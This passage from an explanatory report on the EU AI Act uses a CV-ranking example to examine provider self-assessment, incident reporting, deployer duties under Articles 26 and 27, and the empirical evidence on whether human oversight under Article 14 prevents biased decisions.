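| Accuracy and security (15) | Declared accuracy, signed test reports | E, for the declared figures; authorities, for both |
| Quality management (17) | Written procedures and assigned responsibilities | Authorities |
| Conformity assessment (43) | Signed declaration of conformity | Authorities; the public, through the database |
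| Registration (49) | Database entry | The public |
| Monitoring (72) | Monitoring plan and performance data | Authorities |

Of these records, only the database is openly available to A. It will contain the system's purpose, a basic description of how it works and the manual, but A can't look the system up without knowing which one E used. Systems for policing and migration are listed in a non-public section. The records that could show whether S tested for the bias that harmed A are in the technical file, which the Act gives A no right to see. An equality body that takes up A's case has a much better chance of seeing it.

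### Most providers assess themselves

In the hiring example, S assesses its own system before the sale, with no outside check. Article 43 sets this form of conformity assessment, called internal control, for most Annex III systems. S's staff verify that the quality system meets Article 17, compare the technical file with the requirements, and confirm that the design process and monitoring match the file. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to do assessments. Even providers of biometric systems can choose internal control if they have fully applied the official standards. AI in Annex I products follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product.

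The legislators justify this in recital 125. Professional certifiers have experience of product safety, but AI systems in areas such as hiring pose a different kind of risk, so third-party assessment is limited "at least in an initial phase". This reasoning has some merit. Few auditors in 2024 could have told S whether its ranking was fair, and a compulsory certificate from an auditor who doesn't know what to look for mainly adds expense. S also knows its system better than an outside auditor would, and may update it often.

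In a June 2021 joint opinion on the draft Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for third-party assessment, rather than self-assessment, to be the general rule for high-risk systems, partly because the risks were not yet fully understood. A developer that assesses its own system also has an interest in passing, and it chooses many of the thresholds. When a system ranks applicants, those rejected seldom learn that the ranking was faulty, so a careless self-assessment can go unnoticed for years.

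But outside assessment has failed too. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to examine the devices themselves or make unannounced visits, unless there was evidence of a problem. An auditor who only read S's paperwork would probably add little, but one who ran the system on an independent set of CVs could find a bias that S had missed or preferred not to look for. That seems the strongest case for changing the rule. Article 43 lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to other Annex III systems, taking into account how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

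### When something goes wrong

When an AI system malfunctions or is involved in some other incident, Article 3(49) classes the event as a "serious incident" if it has one of four results, even indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

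The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the reporting deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is ten days, and a suspected link is enough. It is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. An incomplete first report is acceptable. S would report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. If M sold a ranking system built on its own model, it would normally report to the AI Office instead. (Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report incidents involving the models.)

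After reporting the incident, S must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. An engineer who finds the bias and retrains the model before informing them could therefore put S in breach. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, and must tell the bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights.

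The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability for providers among the aims of reporting serious incidents. In the draft, the Commission interprets indirect harm broadly. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), it includes harm to qualified applicants when a discriminatory AI-based selection procedure disadvantages them. A's rejection could therefore be a serious incident, and if the same bias affects women at employers in several countries, S may have only two days to report it.

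But the deadlines start when someone becomes aware of an incident, and discrimination may go unnoticed because R sees a plausible list, A gets a polite rejection, and S may see neither. Courts can also take years to decide whether the ranking breached equality law, while S has to form a view in days, knowing that its report may later be used as evidence against it. Reporting probably works better for a collapsed patient or a power cut than for discrimination.

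Article 73, on reporting incidents, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But those postponed sections include the classification rules in Article 6, so for now no system is legally high-risk and providers have no incidents to report under Article 73. If S's system had discriminated against A in early December 2026, S would almost certainly have had no duty under Article 73 to tell anyone.

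## What must the organisation that uses the system answer for?

In early December 2026, E would have had little more to answer for than S. Article 26 lists the main duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, these duties start on the same dates as those of providers, which for E is 2 December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers the organisations that use them.

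It will then matter who the deployer is. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that an organisation has "authority" over a system if it takes responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it actually uses the system and its outputs. The organisation doesn't need technical control, so E is the deployer even if the software runs on S's servers. The guidelines are non-binding and concern Article 50, but the Act uses the same definition of a deployer throughout.

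A company also remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf. But a company that orders an advertisement from an agency, and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, is not a deployer. By the same logic, if E gives its vacancy to a recruitment agency, and the agency chooses to rank the applicants with S's system and sends E the top five, the agency is probably the deployer, not E. If so, an employer could avoid the deployer's duties by leaving the choice of method to an agency.

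### Article 26, from the manual to the off switch

*Article 26*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the deployer's duties in twelve paragraphs. E must take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to S's instructions (paragraph 1). In practice, someone at E has to read the manual and turn it into rules for staff. If the manual warns that rankings are unreliable for people with career breaks, E might tell its recruiters to read those CVs in full, whatever the score.

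E must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (paragraph 2). R arguably lacks authority if R needs a manager's permission to move an applicant up the list, and lacks support if R has one afternoon to review 400 CVs. Even an overseer who has all four may fail to notice a bad ranking.

E must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only to the extent that it controls them (paragraph 4). This duty fits hiring awkwardly, because applicants write their own CVs and a single CV can't be representative. It makes more sense if E uploads records of past hires to adjust the ranking.

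E must monitor the running system on the basis of the instructions (paragraph 5). Suppose R notices that nobody with a career break has ever reached the top half of a list. If E has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform S or the distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. It does not need proof of discrimination. Under the product safety rules to which the Act refers, the risk must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

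If E identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform S, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If E can't reach S, the provider's reporting rules apply to E. Unlawful discrimination can be a serious incident, so E may have to report its own breach, which gives it little incentive to look closely for such breaches.

Paragraph 6 sets E's six-month minimum for keeping logs, but people may have much longer than that to sue. In France, someone who suffers discrimination at work has five years from discovering it to sue for compensation. A could therefore sue there long after E had deleted the log.

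Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers (paragraph 7). This would cover E's own employees who apply for a promotion. A doesn't work for E but can rely on paragraph 11, which requires E to inform people that it is using an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The paragraph doesn't specify what the notice must contain, but Recital 93 suggests that it should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation under the Act.

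Article 26 places extra duties on public bodies. They must register their use of the system and may not use one that is missing from the EU database (paragraph 8). When police use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect, they generally have to request authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours, and may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the match (paragraph 10). Article 26 sets no equivalent limit on employers' decisions, although data protection law restricts fully automated ones.

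E must cooperate with the authorities when they act in relation to the system (paragraph 12). According to recital 31 of the Omnibus, most deployers remain under national supervision even where the AI Office supervises the provider. The main exception is a deployer in the same corporate group as the provider.

Many of these duties depend on information or functions that only S can supply.

| E's duty | What E controls | What E needs from S |
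|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Its own working rules | A manual specific enough to follow |
| Assign oversight | R's training, time and powers | Ways to interpret and reverse a ranking |
| Check input data | Application forms and uploaded records | A description of the data the system needs |
| Monitor and suspend | Attention to its own results; the decision to stop | Known risks, expected accuracy, news of faults elsewhere |
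| Keep logs | Logs on its own computers | Useful log entries, and access to any logs on S's servers |
| Inform workers and applicants | The notice and its timing | The system's purpose and a basic description |

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers also have to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Under Article 27, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* reproduces, the assessment must cover:

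- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints

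The deployer must send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office, and update the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. A draft template came out on 16 November 2026 and is open for comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

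Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must do the assessment for every kind of Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure. Other private organisations must do it only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. So if E is a private manufacturer, it has no duty under Article 27, but a public hospital that uses the same software to rank nurses must do the assessment.

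Parliament's June 2023 draft would have required nearly every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out an assessment. The narrower rule saves private employers work, but it's hard to justify on grounds of risk, because applicants face much the same risk at the manufacturer as at the hospital.

It is also unclear which private organisations "provide public services". Recital 96 mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to clarify this, and a draft explanatory notice with the new template now gives guidance on which deployers are covered. As Article 27 is worded, the duty depends on the kind of organisation, so a private school that provides a public service might need an assessment even for using AI to rank applicants for a caretaker's job.

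*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard and that national authorities may scrutinise systems more rigorously before deploying them. The provider's duties, by contrast, are fully harmonised so that products can circulate freely. The paper's interpretation would let public bodies do more than Article 27 requires, but it wouldn't bring E within the article.

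E will probably have to do a different assessment anyway, because the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make decisions that significantly affect them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires E to use the information in S's manual for that assessment. The two assessments overlap so much that the Omnibus lets deployers who need both copy relevant parts of one into the other, or refer to them. But E doesn't have to send its data protection assessment to the market surveillance authority, so an authority may see it only after something has gone wrong.

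### AI literacy and labels

Two of the Act's duties already apply to E. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union justifies the change mainly by the burden on smaller companies (recital 8).

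The measures must take account of what staff already know and of the people on whom the organisation will use the system. They must also cover contractors and others who operate it on E's behalf. A short course on how ranking software can mishandle unusual CVs would meet these requirements better than a general e-mail about AI. From 2 December 2027, E will have to meet a stricter standard for R, because Article 26 requires the people who oversee it to have the necessary competence, not just support in acquiring it.

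Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required deployers to inform people who are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. These transparency duties do not cover a CV ranking. If E has a chatbot on its careers page, the chatbot's provider must design it so that applicants know they are dealing with AI.

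E is more likely to encounter Article 50 in its publicity. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) singles out the labelling duties as directly relevant to employers. Suppose E publishes a recruitment video in which a realistic AI-generated employee praises the company. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) explains that this can be a deepfake even if the employee never existed, because it is enough that such a person plausibly could have. E's intention doesn't matter. E must tell viewers that the video is artificial no later than when they first see it, but it doesn't have to label old videos. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

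### What following the manual does not excuse

If E follows S's instructions, it complies with one paragraph of Article 26. It is also less likely to change the system's purpose and so take over the provider's duties. In a dispute, E can argue that the fault lay in the product. But the duty to suspend use expressly applies to systems that present a risk when used as instructed, so E can't keep relying on the instructions once it has reason to think the ranking is biased.

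Other EU and national law may require more of E, and Article 26(3) preserves those obligations. Equality law, for example, applies to an employer's selection criteria regardless of who wrote the software, and indirect discrimination does not require intent. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A court could take a similar view of an employer that can't explain its rankings.

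In December 2020, a court in Bologna applied equality law to an algorithm in a case that trade unions brought against the delivery company Deliveroo. The company's software gave riders with better scores the first choice of shifts, and marked riders down for missing a booked shift or cancelling late, almost regardless of their reasons. The court found that this indirectly discriminated against riders who went on strike. Unlike Deliveroo, E could argue that it bought its software from another company, but that argument would mainly help it recover money from S.

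National employment law can give workers a say before the system is running. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent to guidelines for selecting new staff, including when AI helped draw them up. If E's ranking criteria amount to such guidelines, E may have to defend "rank by likely retention" to its employees, which the AI Act doesn't require. Sector law can instead make it easier to comply with the Act. Banks that follow the financial rules on internal governance, for example, automatically satisfy the Act's monitoring duty.

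### Can E do its part?

A common objection is that deployers have duties they cannot fulfil alone. E doesn't know what data S used, and S may know little about M's model. If M replaces the model, R may see rankings shift without knowing why. The Act requires a written agreement on information and technical access between S and its suppliers, but not between S and E, so E has to negotiate for anything it needs beyond the manual. A large employer may get it, but a firm that hires three people a year probably won't, and such a firm also has too few applicants to spot a pattern in the rankings.

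But only E knows how it uses the system. S cannot tell whether R has time to read the CVs, whether managers treat the score as final, or whether the job attracts many people returning from parental leave. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) argues that duties should depend partly on control, and that deployers control who uses a system, for which tasks and with what human checks. A model's developer can't ensure that somebody at E is paying attention to the scores.

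The objection seems right about hidden faults but weak about visible ones. E can test the system with pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a career break, without seeing S's code. Since the Omnibus, E may also process data on ethnic origin to look for bias, under the same strict conditions as S, though Article 4a does not require it to. Article 26 limits the duties on input data and logs to what E controls. It doesn't limit the monitoring duty in the same way, so a court may have to decide how much a small employer should have noticed.

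### From the board to the recruiter

The Act requires S, but not E, to have an accountability framework. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so E might have no record of who bought the system, chose retention as the criterion or decided how many CVs R should check. An authority could still demand answers from E, but E's managers might not know them.

A workable chain of accountability would start with the managers who approve the purchase and its purpose. The head of recruitment would answer to them for the criterion, the training and R's workload. R would answer for checking the rankings and reporting problems. Somebody must also have the power to suspend the system across the company, and R needs a quick way to reach that person. Otherwise E could still be using the ranking months after R notices the bias.

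The European Commission confirms that employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers, so R cannot be fined as an operator under the Act. But a self-employed headhunter who uses S's system is both deployer and overseer, and can be fined as an operator.

An authority may not need to establish who at E was at fault. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR for breaches by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, without first identifying that person. The breach must be intentional or negligent, but management need not have known about it. The Court has not decided whether the same reasoning applies to the AI Act.

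This allocation makes sense because E controls R's training, time and authority. But a manager who gave R 400 CVs to check in an afternoon may still be tempted to blame R for the result. R has some recourse. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of its rules, and the AI Office has launched tools for reporting suspected breaches, according to Angene.

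## Can a human overseer prevent bad decisions?

The AI Act gives human overseers a role because legislators expected some risks to remain despite the developer's work before the sale. Article 14 describes human oversight as a way to prevent or minimise those risks. Whether people can do this is an empirical question. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits long before computers ranked CVs, and the results so far are not very encouraging.

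### What R must be able to do

From 2 December 2027, S must supply its system in a form that enables an overseer to do five things. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists them in paragraph 4:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the output
- interpret the output correctly (a score of 72 might be A's predicted chance of staying two years, not a mark for quality)
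- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or something similar

S can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for E to take. The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a stop button matters less for a ranking than for a machine that could hurt someone, because E's staff can go back to reading CVs if they stop the ranking.

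E must appoint a suitable person, but Article 14 does not require R to approve every ranking. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the article requires that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that "effectively overseen" must mean a real capacity to reduce risk. If so, a recruiter who approves rankings without being able to judge them does not satisfy Article 14.

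The wording on automation bias is weaker than the rest. S has to enable R to remain *aware* of the bias, which a warning on the screen might achieve, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily stop people from having it.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Recital 73, one of them can be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system to log each check automatically.

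EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A police force might be able to use this exception, but a stadium screening for banned fans can't. The exception is uncomfortable because a false match by the police can lead to an arrest.

If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, and they make their mistakes independently, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But the system searches a large database for faces that look alike, so both checkers see the same deceptively similar pair of faces and may well make the same mistake.

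In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on a real system for screening passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Human review may therefore help less when the reviewer lacks proper training.

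### Do recruiters correct a biased system?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that comes close to R's situation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more money if they chose well.

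Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 used a "generic" AI that considered both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. Those who used an AI could see how it had graded each characteristic, and the researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

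Despite this warning, they followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the generic AI, this became a bias against women, and Italian applicants also lost out. The fair AI removed the gender bias but didn't reduce the nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the AI, however. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and this did not cancel out its discrimination. It also led them to choose worse employees. In the hiring task, the people they picked with the generic AI's help got about 60 sums right on average,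 while the AI's own choices would have got about 65.

The sample is unusually good, since most such experiments use students or online volunteers. But the stakes were a few euros, each applicant was a list of six characteristics, and nobody had to justify a choice to a boss or a court. A commercial product would also be unlikely to display a double plus next to "male". We can therefore infer little from the 55% about how often R would accept S's ranking. The result on discrimination is more worrying, because the participants were experienced and the researchers had told them about the bias. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override.

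People can also follow a biased system much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. They weren't professional recruiters, and the researchers chose how strong the bias was, so R might do better, though it would be unwise for E to assume so.

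What people already believe may affect which recommendations they accept. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, describes three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers' contracts. They received a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The 605 participants in the first experiment relied no more on the algorithm than on the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias.

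The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this but also found that people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whoever had made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

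For A, selective adherence could be worse than plain automation bias. If R already suspects that people with career breaks are unreliable, A's low ranking will seem reasonable. R might then correct the system's random mistakes but leave the discriminatory ones.

### People and AI together

There are still few hiring experiments, but researchers have compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, as R would.

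Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines gains and losses, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, combining the two improved on both (effect size 0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. At recognising birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task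 are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This is a problem for the theory behind Article 14. E will probably buy S's system because it believes the system ranks applicants better than E's recruiters do, and a human check is least likely to improve accuracy when the system is better than the people checking it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and the findings are similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of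 the data may be wrong, but the similarity to the earlier figures is reassuring.

Neither analysis directly measures oversight in the sense of Article 14. Most of the experiments measure average performance, while R's task is to prevent serious harm. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches the one ranking that would have excluded every applicant over 50 could be worth having. The experiments also vary greatly, so the pooled figures can't predict what will happen at E.

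### Doctors, social workers and judges

Medical experiments show more clearly how automation bias works, because there is usually a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), the advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In 29, it helped them correct a mistake. Under time pressure, the advice did not mislead them more often, but their estimates were further from the truth when it did.

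A common proposal is to have AI systems explain their outputs. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians, published in 2023. Advice from a deliberately biased AI reduced the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, from 73%. When the AI also showed which parts of an X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by about nine points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this and later trials, reports that doctors using AI have not always done better than the AI alone.

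The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. If R can accept a ranking with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, S and E should expect few changes.

Evidence from outside experiments is more mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child welfare workers some wrong risk scores for several months or more. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information about the family that the faulty score did not reflect. R may not have this advantage, because S's system has already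 processed the CV that R would use to check its output.

Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when the state made them consider a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, but drifted back to their old habits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites this case in its evidence on oversight and warns that human checks tend to become rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Of all this research, the studies of child welfare workers and judges come closest to showing what real overseers do, because they made real decisions and faced the consequences. But neither group was working at high volume, such as checking hundreds of cases in an afternoon.

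### 400 CVs in an afternoon

Suppose R reviews 400 CVs a day at 20 seconds each, which takes two hours and 13 minutes. The system badly misranks 5% of the applicants, or 20 people, and R notices 30% of these mistakes. R then catches six mistakes a day and misses 14, which adds up to 3,080 missed over a working year of 220 days.

R will also make some good rankings wrong. If R wrongly changes 2% of the other 380, that adds about eight mistakes, for a total of 22 wrong rankings that day instead of 20. At this detection rate, R adds more mistakes than R corrects if R wrongly changes more than about 1.6% of the good rankings.

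The table compares this with alternatives. A slower review is assumed to raise the detection rate to 60% and halve the rate of wrong changes to 1%. Figures are rounded to whole people.

| Review | R's time | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Wrong rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All 400 CVs, 20 seconds each | 2 h 13 min | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| All 400 CVs, 2 minutes each | 13 h 20 min | 12 | 4 | 12 |
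| 80 doubtful CVs, 100 seconds each, containing 15 of the 20 mistakes | 2 h 13 min | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| 80 doubtful CVs, 100 seconds each, containing 5 of the 20 mistakes | 2 h 13 min | 3 | 1 | 18 |

Spending two minutes reviewing each CV would take about two full-time recruiters, which may cost more than the software saves. Reviewing only the doubtful cases would take an afternoon and achieve the same result, provided that the system identifies those cases correctly. But if the system has learned to mark down career breaks, it may reject an applicant who took one without flagging the case as doubtful, and the recruiter will never see that CV.

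These rates are invented, and a count treats all mistakes as equal. Preventing discrimination is surely worth more than avoiding a slightly wrong order among similar applicants. The detection rate may also fall as the system improves and mistakes become rarer. In a visual search experiment that resembled checking luggage for weapons, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A recruiter who finds nothing wrong for three weeks will probably look less carefully. An AI agent that takes many actions a minute would leave an overseer even less time to check each one.

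### Who benefits from having an overseer?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most people can't do the oversight required, and that the policies do harm as a result. An agency can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and the officials who chose the algorithm and the company that built it can avoid responsibility for its faults.

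The Act is less open to this criticism than many of the policies Green studied. It requires oversight in addition to its rules on data, testing and accuracy, and under the Commission's draft guidelines, having human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk class. But S assesses its own compliance, and describing an override button in a technical file is much easier than proving that anyone uses it well. E can truthfully tell A that "a recruiter reviewed your application" even if R spent only 20 seconds on it. Data protection law distinguishes such token involvement from a real human decision.

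A human overseer may also be blamed for failures they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the operators and the pilots.

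In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little about the complacency that automation predictably causes. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

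Vasquez was partly to blame, but an operator doesn't have to be innocent to be a moral crumple zone. The unfairness is that the operator takes more than their share of the blame. If a company gives someone a monotonous task at which people are known to fail, it shares responsibility for the failure. The Act roughly reflects this on paper, since authorities can fine E but not R. But E can still dismiss R, or tell A and the newspapers that the cause was "human error". E's records of R's workload and training may then be R's best defence.

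### Making oversight work

Critics and supporters of Article 14 partly agree about human oversight. Hardly anyone proposes abolishing it, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for doing it well, acknowledges that researchers don't yet understand when it is effective.

People rely less on bad AI advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Zana Buçinca and colleagues found this in a 2021 experiment with 199 people, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first also takes time, and R can't form an opinion on 400 CVs in an afternoon. S could instead hide the ranking for a random sample of applicants and compare R's judgement with the system's. Seeing the AI's suggestions first may also help when the task is to find people rather than reject them. On one real recruitment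 platform, recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves produced the lists with the best gender balance.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14(4) into questions for developers. Can the system decline to rank someone when it is uncertain, or when the CV is unlike those it was built for? Can overseers adjust rankings freely, or only in predefined exceptional cases? Does anyone use overseers' disagreements with the system to improve it? These are good questions to ask S before signing a contract. It is less certain that explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from them in 2024, whereas the 2026 analysis links them to larger gains over people working alone. They probably help most when R can check them quickly against the CV.

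Training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, so that R has seen it fail. The facial examiners' success suggests that serious training can work, while the passport officers' results suggest that routine practice does not. According to the same work, overseers must also be able to override the system without harming their careers. If E judges R by the number of CVs cleared per hour, E penalises R for taking time to question the system.

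Workload limits follow from the arithmetic, but the Act sets no figure, and a sensible limit will depend on the task. A study of credit lending by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. This supports giving people fewer and harder cases, plus a random sample of the apparently easy ones to catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

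None of this guarantees that R will notice anything, so testing the whole arrangement makes sense. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, proposed testing human oversight and no longer relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes things worse. An article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should make such tests mandatory, and reported an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The final Act requires S to test its system but does not expressly require a test with people like R in charge.

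Such a test need not be expensive. S could mix 100 invented CVs with known ranking errors into a realistic day's work and count how many errors the recruiters correct. If they correct 30, the true detection rate is probably between about 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to show that the safeguard is weak. S would also have to count the good rankings that recruiters make worse. E would have to repeat the test under its own conditions, because recruiters who know that S is watching may try harder than usual.

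Green would go further and move much of the responsibility from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. This suits a welfare office better than a private employer, which isn't accountable to voters. But E could still require its managers to see evidence that the oversight works before they buy an algorithm.

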